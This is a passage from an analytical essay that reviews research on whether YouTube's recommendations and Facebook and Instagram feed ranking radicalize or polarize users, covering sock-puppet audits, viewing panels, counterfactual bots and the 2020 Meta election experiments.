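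Haroon and colleagues read the same audit less favourably. Their 2022 preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, reports that 16% of Ledwich and Zaitsev's recommendation pathways led from moderate channels to extreme ones, 11% on the left and 5% on the right. Whether that is a lot depends on which channels count as extreme, and the studies differ on this.

The largest audit is the published version of that preprint, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated browsers that imitate users. Each puppet belonged to one of five groups, from very left to very right, and watched 100 videos from its group for 30 seconds each. It then recorded the homepage that YouTube offered, opened a randomly chosen political video, and followed the "up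 next" recommendation for 20 steps, as a viewer on autoplay would.

The researchers scored each video by who had tweeted about it. They counted how many well-known liberal accounts (L) and conservative accounts (R) those people followed, and computed

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who tweet a video follow 90 conservative accounts and 10 liberal ones, the video scores +0.8, which puts it in the very-right group. The score reflects the audience more than the content, so an ordinary campaign speech could score close to +1 if only conservatives shared it.

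The homepages matched the training fairly closely. The first video came from the very right for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and from the very left for 58.0% of the very-left ones. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, the shares were 48.0% and 33.6%. But 8.3% of the very-right puppets got a first video from the left or very left.

Following the trail changed much less. The average slant went from +0.77 to +0.79 among the very-right videos that very-right puppets saw, and from −0.75 to −0.79 among the very-left videos that very-left puppets saw. Both changes are statistically significant, as expected with so many puppets, but they cover only 1% and 2% of the scale. The mix of videos shifted more. For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos was 1.7 times its starting level after one step and still about 1.37 times its starting level at step 20. For very-left puppets,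 the share of very-left videos changed little. The right-wing increase therefore came mostly at the first click, which doesn't look much like a gradual descent.

The preprint had described similar shifts, of 0.05 on the right and 0.06 on the left, as a move toward "increasingly radical content". In the published article, Haroon and colleagues call the shifts too small to matter much for democracy. Citing the preprint as proof of radicalization therefore relies on a claim they later toned down.

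They did find that the share of recommendations leading to "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Earlier studies had compiled the lists of these channels, 4,150 in all. Of all the puppets, 36.1% encountered at least one such recommendation, as did 40% of the very-right ones. These percentages are consistent with the low rate at each step. If 2% of recommendations at each of 20 steps were problematic, and each step were independent, about a third of the puppets would encounter one by chance. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who has audited YouTube himself, told Tech Policy Press, for *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*, that the results do show more extreme recommendations further along the trail.

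The combined list of problematic channels is broad, though. It includes white nationalists and QAnon, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcasters. Joe Rogan's channel is the most popular of that group in the study that supplied its list. A viewer who goes from a news clip to one of Rogan's videos is not necessarily moving toward increasingly extreme content.

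*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2022) used real people's accounts instead of accounts that watch 100 videos from a single ideological group for exactly 30 seconds each, which no real person does. The same team's Brookings article, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, explains that 527 people installed a browser plug-in in autumn 2020 and logged in to YouTube as usual. Each started from one of 25 videos and followed recommendations for 20 steps by a fixed rule, such as always clicking the third.

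By the end, liberals and conservatives got slightly different recommendations, though these overlapped a great deal. Everyone's recommendations drifted toward moderately conservative videos, and this drift was much larger than the gap between the two groups. The team also looked for individual rabbit holes, which they defined as recommendations that were both narrow in range and further to one side than 95% of all recommendations. They found these for 14 participants, or about 3%. Because the 95% threshold is relative, some videos would count as extreme even on a platform with very little extreme content.

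The team has since revised one of these conclusions. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,639 people from the same autumn. Some followed a fixed rule, while others clicked on whatever interested them most. Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people, but only when they chose for themselves. Under the fixed rules there was no difference, not even the very mild one that the earlier version had reported.

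In both groups, the video on screen strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations. Earlier videos mattered much less, and the influence came mostly from the last two. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole", in which YouTube offers more of whatever is playing. They found no tendency toward the extremes. As people continued, their recommendations narrowed and again moved toward moderately conservative videos, regardless of the person's party.

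This comparison is good evidence that YouTube wasn't sorting people by party on its own. But it doesn't rule out that the algorithm contributes to the sorting when people do choose, because each choice changes what YouTube offers next. It also covers a single session, which is too short to show what happens over months.

The rightward drift has more support, because Haroon and colleagues found something similar with a different measure of ideology. They trained some puppets on equal amounts of very-left and very-right videos, and YouTube filled their homepages mostly with videos from the right. But the algorithm may not have favoured the right, because the same drift would appear if YouTube had more conservative videos to recommend, as Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

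*The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes* (Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues, 2026) maps YouTube's recommendations without following individual viewers. It covers 15,455 videos and 154,311 recommendation links on 40 topics. Conspiracy videos formed small, sparse networks centred on a few videos. A video's view count predicted how often YouTube recommended it, but its emotional tone did not. This is some evidence against the idea that YouTube favours videos for being negative, although an angry tone could still lead to more recommendations by bringing a video more views.

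### Records of what people watched

Audits show what YouTube offers people, but not what they choose to watch. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for people who had moved toward extreme channels. The researchers collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels, and sorted the channels into four types. Alt-right channels promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. Alt-lite channels entertained such ideas but denied supporting white supremacy. Intellectual Dark Web channels discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Large media channels served as a comparison.

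The researchers then tracked commenters from year to year. Of those they could still track who had commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, commented on at least one Alt-right video by 2018. The figure was about 5% for people who had commented only on the media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the two milder communities, while no more than 6% had started with the media channels.

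This is the best evidence that many people moved from milder channels to extreme ones, but it is much weaker evidence about why they moved. Some of the comments may have been hostile, and someone with a growing interest in far-right politics would probably pass through the milder channels on any website.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether recommendations could have carried people along this route. From May to July 2019 they recorded more than two million video recommendations, plus the related channels that YouTube suggested on channel pages. They then simulated viewers who took five random steps through these suggestions. About 4% of the viewers who started from an Alt-lite channel came across an Alt-right channel through related channels, but only about 0.05% did so through video recommendations. Even the second figure is too high for an ordinary viewer, because the simulation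 ignored the more than three quarters of video recommendations that led to channels outside the study. The recommendations weren't personalized, however, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it is hard to draw firm conclusions from them about the algorithm's role.

A panel study records the browsing of a large sample of people over months or years. Hosseinmardi and colleagues published one in 2021, using the records of more than 300,000 people. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, they reasoned that if YouTube's algorithm caused people to watch radical videos, people should consume more radical content on YouTube than elsewhere. Instead, people's tastes on YouTube closely matched their tastes on other sites. Consistent with this, people in the panel on average didn't watch more radical content over time or later in a session,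 according to *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024).

The match between sites suggests that people bring their existing tastes to YouTube, but it would also appear if YouTube had changed their tastes first and they had then sought out similar websites. Recommendations also played some part in the viewing. The 2022 preprint by Haroon and colleagues quotes panel figures showing that 31.8% of views of extreme videos came from video recommendations and another 8.5% from the homepage.

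The panel records did not include which recommendations people saw and ignored, or which channels they subscribed to. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues collected this information for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record their viewing and the recommendations on each page, for a median of 133 days. The researchers recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed strong resentment about race or gender, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

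Only 6.1% of participants watched any extremist videos, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the sample's total time on them. For "alternative" channels, which are less extreme, the figures were 15.4% and 1.7%. Most extremist views (84.7%) came from people who had chosen to subscribe to at least one extremist channel. Viewers also tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier. The model predicts 0.4 minutes a week of alternative videos for someone with the lowest possible score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest, though the second estimate has a range of 76 to 1,933.

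Links from other sites led to 46.6% of views of extremist videos, 52.4% of views of alternative ones, and about 41% of views of ordinary ones, so they were a common route to all three kinds. The linking sites differed more between the kinds. Some 9.3% of views of extremist videos came directly after a visit to an alternative social media site such as Gab or 4chan, a high share for sites with so few users.

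Chen and colleagues also defined "rabbit hole" strictly and counted how often one occurred. They started with every visit in which someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, then applied three more conditions.

| Condition (each added to those above) | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
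| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One percent of participants (confidence interval 0.3% to 1.8%) met all four conditions and ended on an extremist video. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's active American users at more than 250 million, so 1% would be 2.5 million people in about five months.

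When someone had an extremist video open, 41.1% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos, while such recommendations were very rare beside ordinary videos. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding that YouTube mostly recommends videos similar to the one playing.

### Bots that copy a real person

Neither design shows what the same person would have watched if YouTube had done all the choosing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues built what they call counterfactual bots to answer this. They took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, and ran the bots in early 2023. For each history, the method works as follows:

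1. The researchers take 120 consecutive videos from one person's record.
2. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account, watch the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, watches the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three watch 60 videos that YouTube recommends. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
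4. The researchers give every video the partisan score of its channel, with zero as the centre and positive scores on the right, and compare the control with the other three.

The result of interest is a subtraction:

gap = partisanship of the control's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

If YouTube were pulling this person toward the extreme right, the three bots that follow its recommendations would end up further right than the control, and the gap would be negative. The test needs four bots because YouTube would show a different page to a bot that had watched something different. The team repeated the procedure up to three times for each viewing history because even identical accounts get somewhat different recommendations.

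Heavy far-right viewers are rare, at about 1% of the histories, so the team selected them deliberately. Of the 125 selected histories, 93 were far right to varying degrees and 32 were centrist. The team used only the first 60 videos of each history to choose them, because selecting people who watched far-right videos throughout would itself have made the control look more extreme.

For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched more moderate videos than the real person had, and this gap grew with the amount of far-right material in the first 60 videos. For centrists there was little difference, with an effect size below 0.2 according to the 2023 preprint. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

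Hosseinmardi and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the gap from what the bots had watched in the first phase. Its constant term was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for random homepage videos. Partisan scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, so these are shifts of about 0.36, 0.20 and 0.59 SD toward the centre. But the constant is the predicted gap for a history with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos, not the average gap for YouTube's users, most of whom watch centrist videos and show hardly any gap.

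The coefficient on far-right viewing is more informative. Each additional far-right video in the first phase widened the gap for the top sidebar video by about 0.003, so twenty more would widen it by about 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap did not steadily grow or shrink as the bots took more steps, which is evidence against a gradual descent.

The team ran a second experiment to see how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. After roughly 30 of the centrist's videos, the sidebar looked, on average, like that of someone who had never watched far-right videos, and the length of the far-right history made little difference. The homepage's average score also became moderate after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations remained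 after 90. The homepage changed more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

Someone who loses interest in far-right videos can therefore get a different sidebar fairly soon if they watch other things. But a person, unlike a bot, might be tempted by the far-right video still on the homepage.

The experiment also had practical limits. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, the histories came only from desktop computers, and the channel scores miss differences between videos on the same channel. More importantly, the gap that Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the user's "preference" may include tastes that YouTube's past recommendations helped form, because the control replays everything the person watched, including recommended videos.

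### Why the designs disagree

Haroon and colleagues describe YouTube recommendations that favour the user's own side, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe recommendations that moderate the user. The results are compatible because the first team compares the recommendations with a neutral feed and the second compares them with what the user already watches. Both comparisons can be made with Haroon's very-right puppets. They had watched only very-right videos, and about half of their homepage was then very right, which is far more than a centrist puppet got but far less than they had been watching.

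Tufekci said that YouTube leads people to something more extreme than they started with, so the right comparison for her claim is with what the viewer already watches. A neutral feed is a better comparison for the concern that people rarely hear from the other side.

A deeper problem is that a bot has no preferences. Suppose a sidebar offers Ana 30 videos, 27 moderate and three furious attacks on the party she votes against. A bot that picks at random will usually watch a moderate one. Ana may pick a furious one every time, and YouTube will then recommend more of them. The average recommendation would be more moderate than what Ana watches, so the method would indicate a moderating effect, even though YouTube had recommended every video she watched. Brown and colleagues' free-choice group, where the difference between Republicans and other people appeared, is the closest thing to a test of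 this.

Viewing records include Ana's choices but don't show what led to them. If she watched ten of the furious videos this month, they can't show whether she has always liked such videos or learned to like them from recommendations two years ago. A survey of her attitudes wouldn't settle this either, unless it took place before she first used YouTube. Chen and colleagues measured sexism in 2018, when many of their participants had probably been watching YouTube for years.

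Averages are also a poor guide to the people who matter most here. If 0.6% of participants account for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos, we can learn almost nothing about them from the average participant. Hosseinmardi and colleagues handled this problem better than anyone else by seeking out heavy viewers, but their most extreme group still contained only 17 histories, and its average could easily miss the occasional person whose viewing YouTube does make more extreme.

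All of these designs also take the supply of videos as given. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* argues that extremism depends on what creators produce as well as on what viewers want, and that platforms reward both. If uploaders make angrier videos because angry videos do well, those videos become available to both the control and the other bots, so subtracting the control's results removes the effect from the estimate.

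The studies of bots and volunteers also took place in web browsers, where a viewer chooses from a homepage or sidebar. On TikTok or YouTube Shorts, the next short video starts when the viewer swipes, so the algorithm makes more of the choices and can learn from how long each video stays on screen. There is no good reason to assume the browser results apply to these feeds. An equivalent test would have to copy real swiping and watching times as well as the list of videos.

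### Testing a system that YouTube had already changed

In early 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce "recommendations of borderline content and content that could misinform users in harmful ways" (quoted in Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*). Borderline content comes close to breaking YouTube's rules. According to Chen and colleagues, the company later reported that watch time from recommendations had fallen by 50% for borderline content and harmful misinformation, and by 70% for channels to which the viewer didn't subscribe.

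Nearly all the strong evidence is more recent than the announcement. Brown and colleagues and Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in 2023. Even Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recorded their recommendations in the summer of 2019. Tufekci wrote in March 2018, so moderate sidebar recommendations in 2023 don't show that she was wrong about what she saw.

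Outsiders have only partly checked YouTube's figures. Chen and colleagues write that nobody had independently evaluated them with data on people's behaviour. They cite simulations, run during and after 2019, in which problematic videos remained reachable but were recommended less often. Tech Policy Press's *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem* notes that a few later studies support the claim that YouTube now promotes fringe videos less often to people who aren't looking for them. Most such studies show only that the level of these recommendations was low after YouTube's changes. A study that began in 2020 can't confirm a drop of 50% or 70%, because it can't compare that level with the earlier one.

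If YouTube's figures are right, recommendations had previously produced two to three times as much viewing of the affected videos. That would mean the older ranker, on its own, recommended a good deal of material that the company itself considered harmful. Critics of YouTube could fairly cite the reduction as evidence for their original complaint.

The evidence from before 2019 consists mainly of viewing records. Horta Ribeiro's study found that commenters moved toward the Alt-right, while Hosseinmardi's earlier panel, which covered 2016 to 2019, found no average trend toward radical videos. Neither study can separate users' tastes from the effect of earlier recommendations. Nobody can now run counterfactual bots on the YouTube of 2017, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge, but the company may still have records that would help.

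The old system may also have affected the newer data. If YouTube led someone to an extremist channel in 2017, and that person liked it and subscribed, they would appear in Chen and colleagues' 2020 data as a subscriber with long-standing resentments who chose the channel freely. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility and treat their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound.

The 2019 changes matter for Goodhart's law because they restricted what an engagement-maximizing ranker could recommend. The later studies are consistent with two explanations. Extreme videos may never have held most viewers' attention especially well, in which case the ranker would rarely have recommended them anyway. Or they may have held attention well, and YouTube suppressed them. The company's own figures favour the second explanation, at least for borderline videos.

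## Platform experiments: the 2020 Meta election studies

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran joint experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds. Researchers outside YouTube cannot do the same there, because they cannot switch its ranker off for some viewers and leave it on for others. In the Meta project, researchers changed the feeds of thousands of volunteers, left other volunteers' feeds alone, and surveyed both groups. The changes greatly altered what people saw, but the surveys detected hardly any difference in their politics.

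### Who controlled the studies

The project followed claims that Facebook and Instagram had influenced people's political beliefs in the 2016 election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led it with Meta's researchers (UT Austin, *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms*, 2023). Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics to join them (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

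The academics proposed the questions and the designs. Meta agreed to reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and they registered their analysis plans publicly before they had the data. Meta couldn't block a paper over findings it disliked. It didn't pay the academics for taking part, but it paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection.

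Meta kept control of the raw data and the software. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta staff wrote the code that turned platform records into data for analysis, and that the academics reviewed it. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, handled the fieldwork with participants. The paper also discloses that several of the academics had received research funding from Meta and that Stroud had done paid consulting for it. UCD, the Irish university where one of the project's critics works, points out that 12 of the 29 co-authors of the best-known paper came from Meta.

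Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, evaluated the collaboration as its official rapporteur. Iyer quotes his view that the studies are "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking", and his complaint that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". These judgments are compatible, because a company that can't suppress findings can still influence which questions researchers study. None of the published experiments tested a stronger engagement ranker, or the same ranker without its guardrails. Those would have been the most informative tests of Goodhart's law, though ethical concerns might have ruled them out.

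### Three months of chronological feeds

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that most directly tested the effects of feed ranking, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. From late August 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. Consenting US adults agreed to share their platform activity, and the researchers invited them to complete five surveys and allow some tracking of their internet use elsewhere. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group on each platform got a chronological feed, while the control group kept the usual ranking.

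The researchers had predicted that chronological feeds would reduce affective and issue polarization. They also expected people to learn less about the campaign and participate less in politics.

People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. This is good evidence that the ranker raises engagement, the first link in the chain. Some of the time went to competitors, with Iyer reporting increases of 36% on TikTok (2.19 hours over the whole study) and 20% on YouTube (5.63 hours). Iyer also reports 73% less time on Facebook and Instagram, but this looks like a mistake. In the companion experiment on reshared posts, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user.

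The researchers used Facebook's estimates of people's politics to label each source as like-minded, cross-cutting (on the other side) or neither. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 48.1% of what the chronological group saw. The chronological group also saw less from cross-cutting sources (18.7%, compared with 20.7% for the control group) and more from the remaining sources, mostly moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences (33.2%, compared with 25.6%).

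On Facebook, the chronological feed cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half, as one would expect if ranking for engagement favours provocative content. But it also increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Untrustworthy content rose on Instagram too, and people saw more political content on both platforms.

The rise in untrustworthy content under the chronological feed counts against the view that the algorithm made everything worse. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Meta's algorithm moves sources down the feed if they repeatedly share misinformation. Switching to a chronological feed removes both this penalty and the ranking for engagement, so the experiment can't show what the engagement weights do by themselves. Ranking for engagement without the penalty might have produced more or less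 untrustworthy content than chronological order did.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing of New York University points out a result in the supplement to Guess's paper that critics would also not expect. Ranking reduced people's exposure to political content from like-minded sources, even though it increased their exposure to like-minded sources overall. Presumably the ranker showed people more of their friends' personal posts, such as those about birthdays, and fewer of their political ones.

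Messing also disputes another paper from the project, which tracked political news among 208 million American adults without changing anyone's feed. According to the paper, liberal and conservative audiences differed more in the news they saw than in the news their friends, pages and groups had made available, which suggests that ranking separates them. Messing objects that this holds only when the data are grouped by website. YouTube, for example, counts as one mixed source even if liberals and conservatives see links to different videos. In the data on individual links, he finds no difference in segregation before and after ranking.

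After three months, the chronological feed had not significantly changed issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes, and it had no detectable effect on turnout. The change in people's feeds was easy to measure, so the lack of significant effects can't be explained by a failure to change what people saw.

### The companion experiments

Other teams in the project changed different parts of the platforms during the same election.

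| Experiment | Participants | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | Not significant |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | Not significant |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Not significant, estimate within ±0.03 SD |
| Leaving the platform | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | −0.031 SD and −0.030 SD, not significant after correction |
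| No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Not detectable |

Guess also led an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds, because critics often blame the share button for spreading lies and anger. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but Platformer reports that they saw more uncivil content. They spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group. They also knew less about the news, which Guess told Princeton SPIA was because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing reshared posts didn't detectably change polarization.

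Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the theory of echo chambers in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measuring how common such chambers were. The median American user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%.

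For half of their participants, Nyhan and colleagues moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed, including nonpolitical ones. They used the strongest demotion that wouldn't leave some feeds nearly empty. The average person in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average person in the treated group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. Most of the replacements came from sources that belonged to neither side, and a smaller share came from cross-cutting sources.

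People partly resisted the change. They were more likely than the control group to engage with each like-minded post they saw, and slightly less likely to engage with each cross-cutting post. The new feed was only slightly more civil, with about seven uncivil posts a day instead of about eight.

Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD in the polarizing direction. None of the eight was significant, and neither was any of the 272 subgroup comparisons after correction for the number of tests. The researchers caution that they only reduced like-minded content, because increasing it would have raised ethical concerns. More of it might still increase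 polarization.

The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow led an experiment that offered some users $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and offered a control group $25 to stay off for one week. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.062 SD to almost exactly zero. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, so one or two were likely to fall below that threshold by chance, and the result was no longer significant after correction. The estimated reduction for Instagram was 0.030 SD, with an interval from a reduction of 0.064 SD to an increase of 0.003 SD.

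People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news, by 0.098 SD, and were slightly better at recognizing misinformation. Their emotional state improved by 0.060 SD. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* gives that last result some support. It reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, and by combining its own data with earlier studies, it estimated a gain of 0.05 SD in well-being. Facebook may therefore slightly worsen people's mood, an effect that a survey about politics would miss. It isn't clear that the ranking causes this, since people who leave Facebook also give up everything else on the site.

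The experiment on political advertisements has less to do with ranking. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed these ads from some people's feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on polarization, knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential ads targeted their own party's supporters, and fundraising ads were the most common kind.

### What the null results exclude

The deactivation interval is easier to judge in degrees on the feeling thermometer. In American election surveys, the average gap between partisans' ratings of the two parties rose from about 27 degrees in 1978 to about 56 in 2020, or roughly 0.7 degrees a year. One standard deviation of that gap is also about 27 degrees. The conversion is approximate, because the spread among Facebook users in 2020 may have differed and the researchers' measure may not correspond exactly to the feeling thermometer.

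| Result | In SD | In degrees | In years of the US rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, best estimate | 0.031 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Leaving Facebook, largest reduction in the interval | 0.062 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fewer like-minded posts, smallest effect the sample could reliably detect | 0.019 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fewer like-minded posts, effect that the authors "confidently rule out" for all eight attitudes | 0.12 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

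If Facebook were keeping Americans' partisan gap 10 degrees wider than it would otherwise be, and the effect wore off within a few weeks of leaving, the deactivation experiment would almost certainly have detected it. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 1 degree, which is more than a year's worth of the national rise. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) later altered feeds on X for ten days and reported shifts that Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* equates to at least three years of change. That would be about 2 degrees, slightly outside the interval for leaving Facebook.

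The experiments provide much less evidence about slow effects. The control group went back to Facebook after a week, so the two groups differed for five weeks. If Facebook caused the entire rise of 0.7 degrees a year, and leaving the site stopped it at once, the rise would have added about 0.07 degrees, or 0.0025 SD, to the control group's gap in that time. That is at the edge of the interval, next to zero, and far too small for the experiment to detect. Even over three months, the difference would be only about 0.0065 SD. With the precision of Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, reliably detecting an effect of that size would take around 200,000 people.

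Polarization began rising decades before Facebook existed, so Facebook can't have caused the entire rise. But the calculation shows that Facebook could have caused all of the recent rise and one of these experiments could still have produced a null result.

If Facebook increased people's partisan gap by 0.8 degrees every five weeks, and the increases accumulated, the gap would grow by more than 8 degrees a year, about twelve times the actual annual rise. So if the best estimate is roughly right, most of the effect must wear off.

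Guess and colleagues recruited participants in the same way as Nyhan and colleagues and had about as many on Facebook, so the two experiments probably have similar precision. A null result for the chronological feed should therefore be about as informative as one for like-minded sources. It is decent evidence against a change of several degrees within three months, but almost no evidence about a change of a fraction of a degree each year.

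### The emergency changes

Facebook's usual ranking changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election. The company wanted to limit false claims of voter fraud by making news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The changes affected the control group, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

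Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on the links that people viewed on Facebook. They found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on 3 November 2020, election day, and lasted until the following March. They argue that this could account for much of the contrast that Guess and colleagues found, in which the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. (This is the increase of more than two thirds, measured from the other side.)

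By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 22% less of it than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. If the changes had an effect only from election day onward, a little over half of the experiment, the figure would be about 32%. In both cases, Facebook's ordinary ranking still reduces untrustworthy content, but by less than the article reported.

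Neither figure is reliable, because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with repeated reports of misinformation. A surge of false stories after the election may also have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes. The start dates of most of the 63 changes are not public. In another study from the project, which traced how posts spread, views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, at about the time Meta was introducing the changes.

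Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caution is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a reader would take it to mean that Facebook might change its ranking in future, not that Facebook had done so halfway through the experiment.

This criticism also applies to the null result for attitudes, but less strongly. Nyhan and colleagues measured their outcomes only after the election, in surveys that ran from 4 to 18 November and from 9 to 23 December, when the emergency changes were probably in force. If the ordinary ranker was more polarizing than the emergency one, the three-month experiments would have underestimated the ordinary ranker's effect. But the deactivation experiment ended on 4 November, so changes that Meta made after the election can't explain why it found so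 little effect.

Bagchi and colleagues also worry that a company could temporarily improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta did this, and the company had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the election. The possibility still matters for future studies, because platforms, unlike researchers, don't register their plans in advance.

### Experienced users and short experiments

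All participants in these experiments had used Facebook or Instagram before the studies began. If years of ranked feeds had already influenced whom they followed and how they felt about the other party, those follows and feelings would still have been in place when a chronological feed replaced the ranked one. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that the researchers behind a later experiment on X suspected that early exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching an algorithm on and switching it off can have unequal effects.

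Such an effect could persist through the accounts that someone follows. In a letter to *Science*, Messing agrees with his opponents that the algorithms that suggest friends, pages and groups may polarize people's networks. Switching to a chronological feed doesn't change those networks. Ana would still see posts from the angry group that Facebook suggested to her in 2017, but in a different order.

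Nyhan and colleagues partly answer this. They found no sign that the effects depended on a participant's age or on how long ago they had joined Facebook. If years of use had made people harder to influence, newer members should have responded more strongly. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the sample having included enough new members, and by 2020 most American adults who wanted a Facebook account had probably had one for years.

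The volunteers were also unusual. Iyer reports that Meta advertised the study to 14.6 million Facebook users and that about 1.3% of those who saw the invitation consented. In Nyhan and colleagues' sample, half had a college degree and 54% leaned toward the Democrats. These participants used Facebook more often than other people and saw more like-minded content, which should have made an effect easier to find. The researchers weighted the responses so that the sample resembled Facebook's adult users, but weighting can correct only for measured differences.

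How much three months can reveal depends on how fast an effect fades. Suppose that ranked feeds have raised Ana's partisan gap by 10 degrees, and that when she stops seeing them the extra gap halves every *h* weeks. After *t* weeks, the share that has gone is

share gone = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

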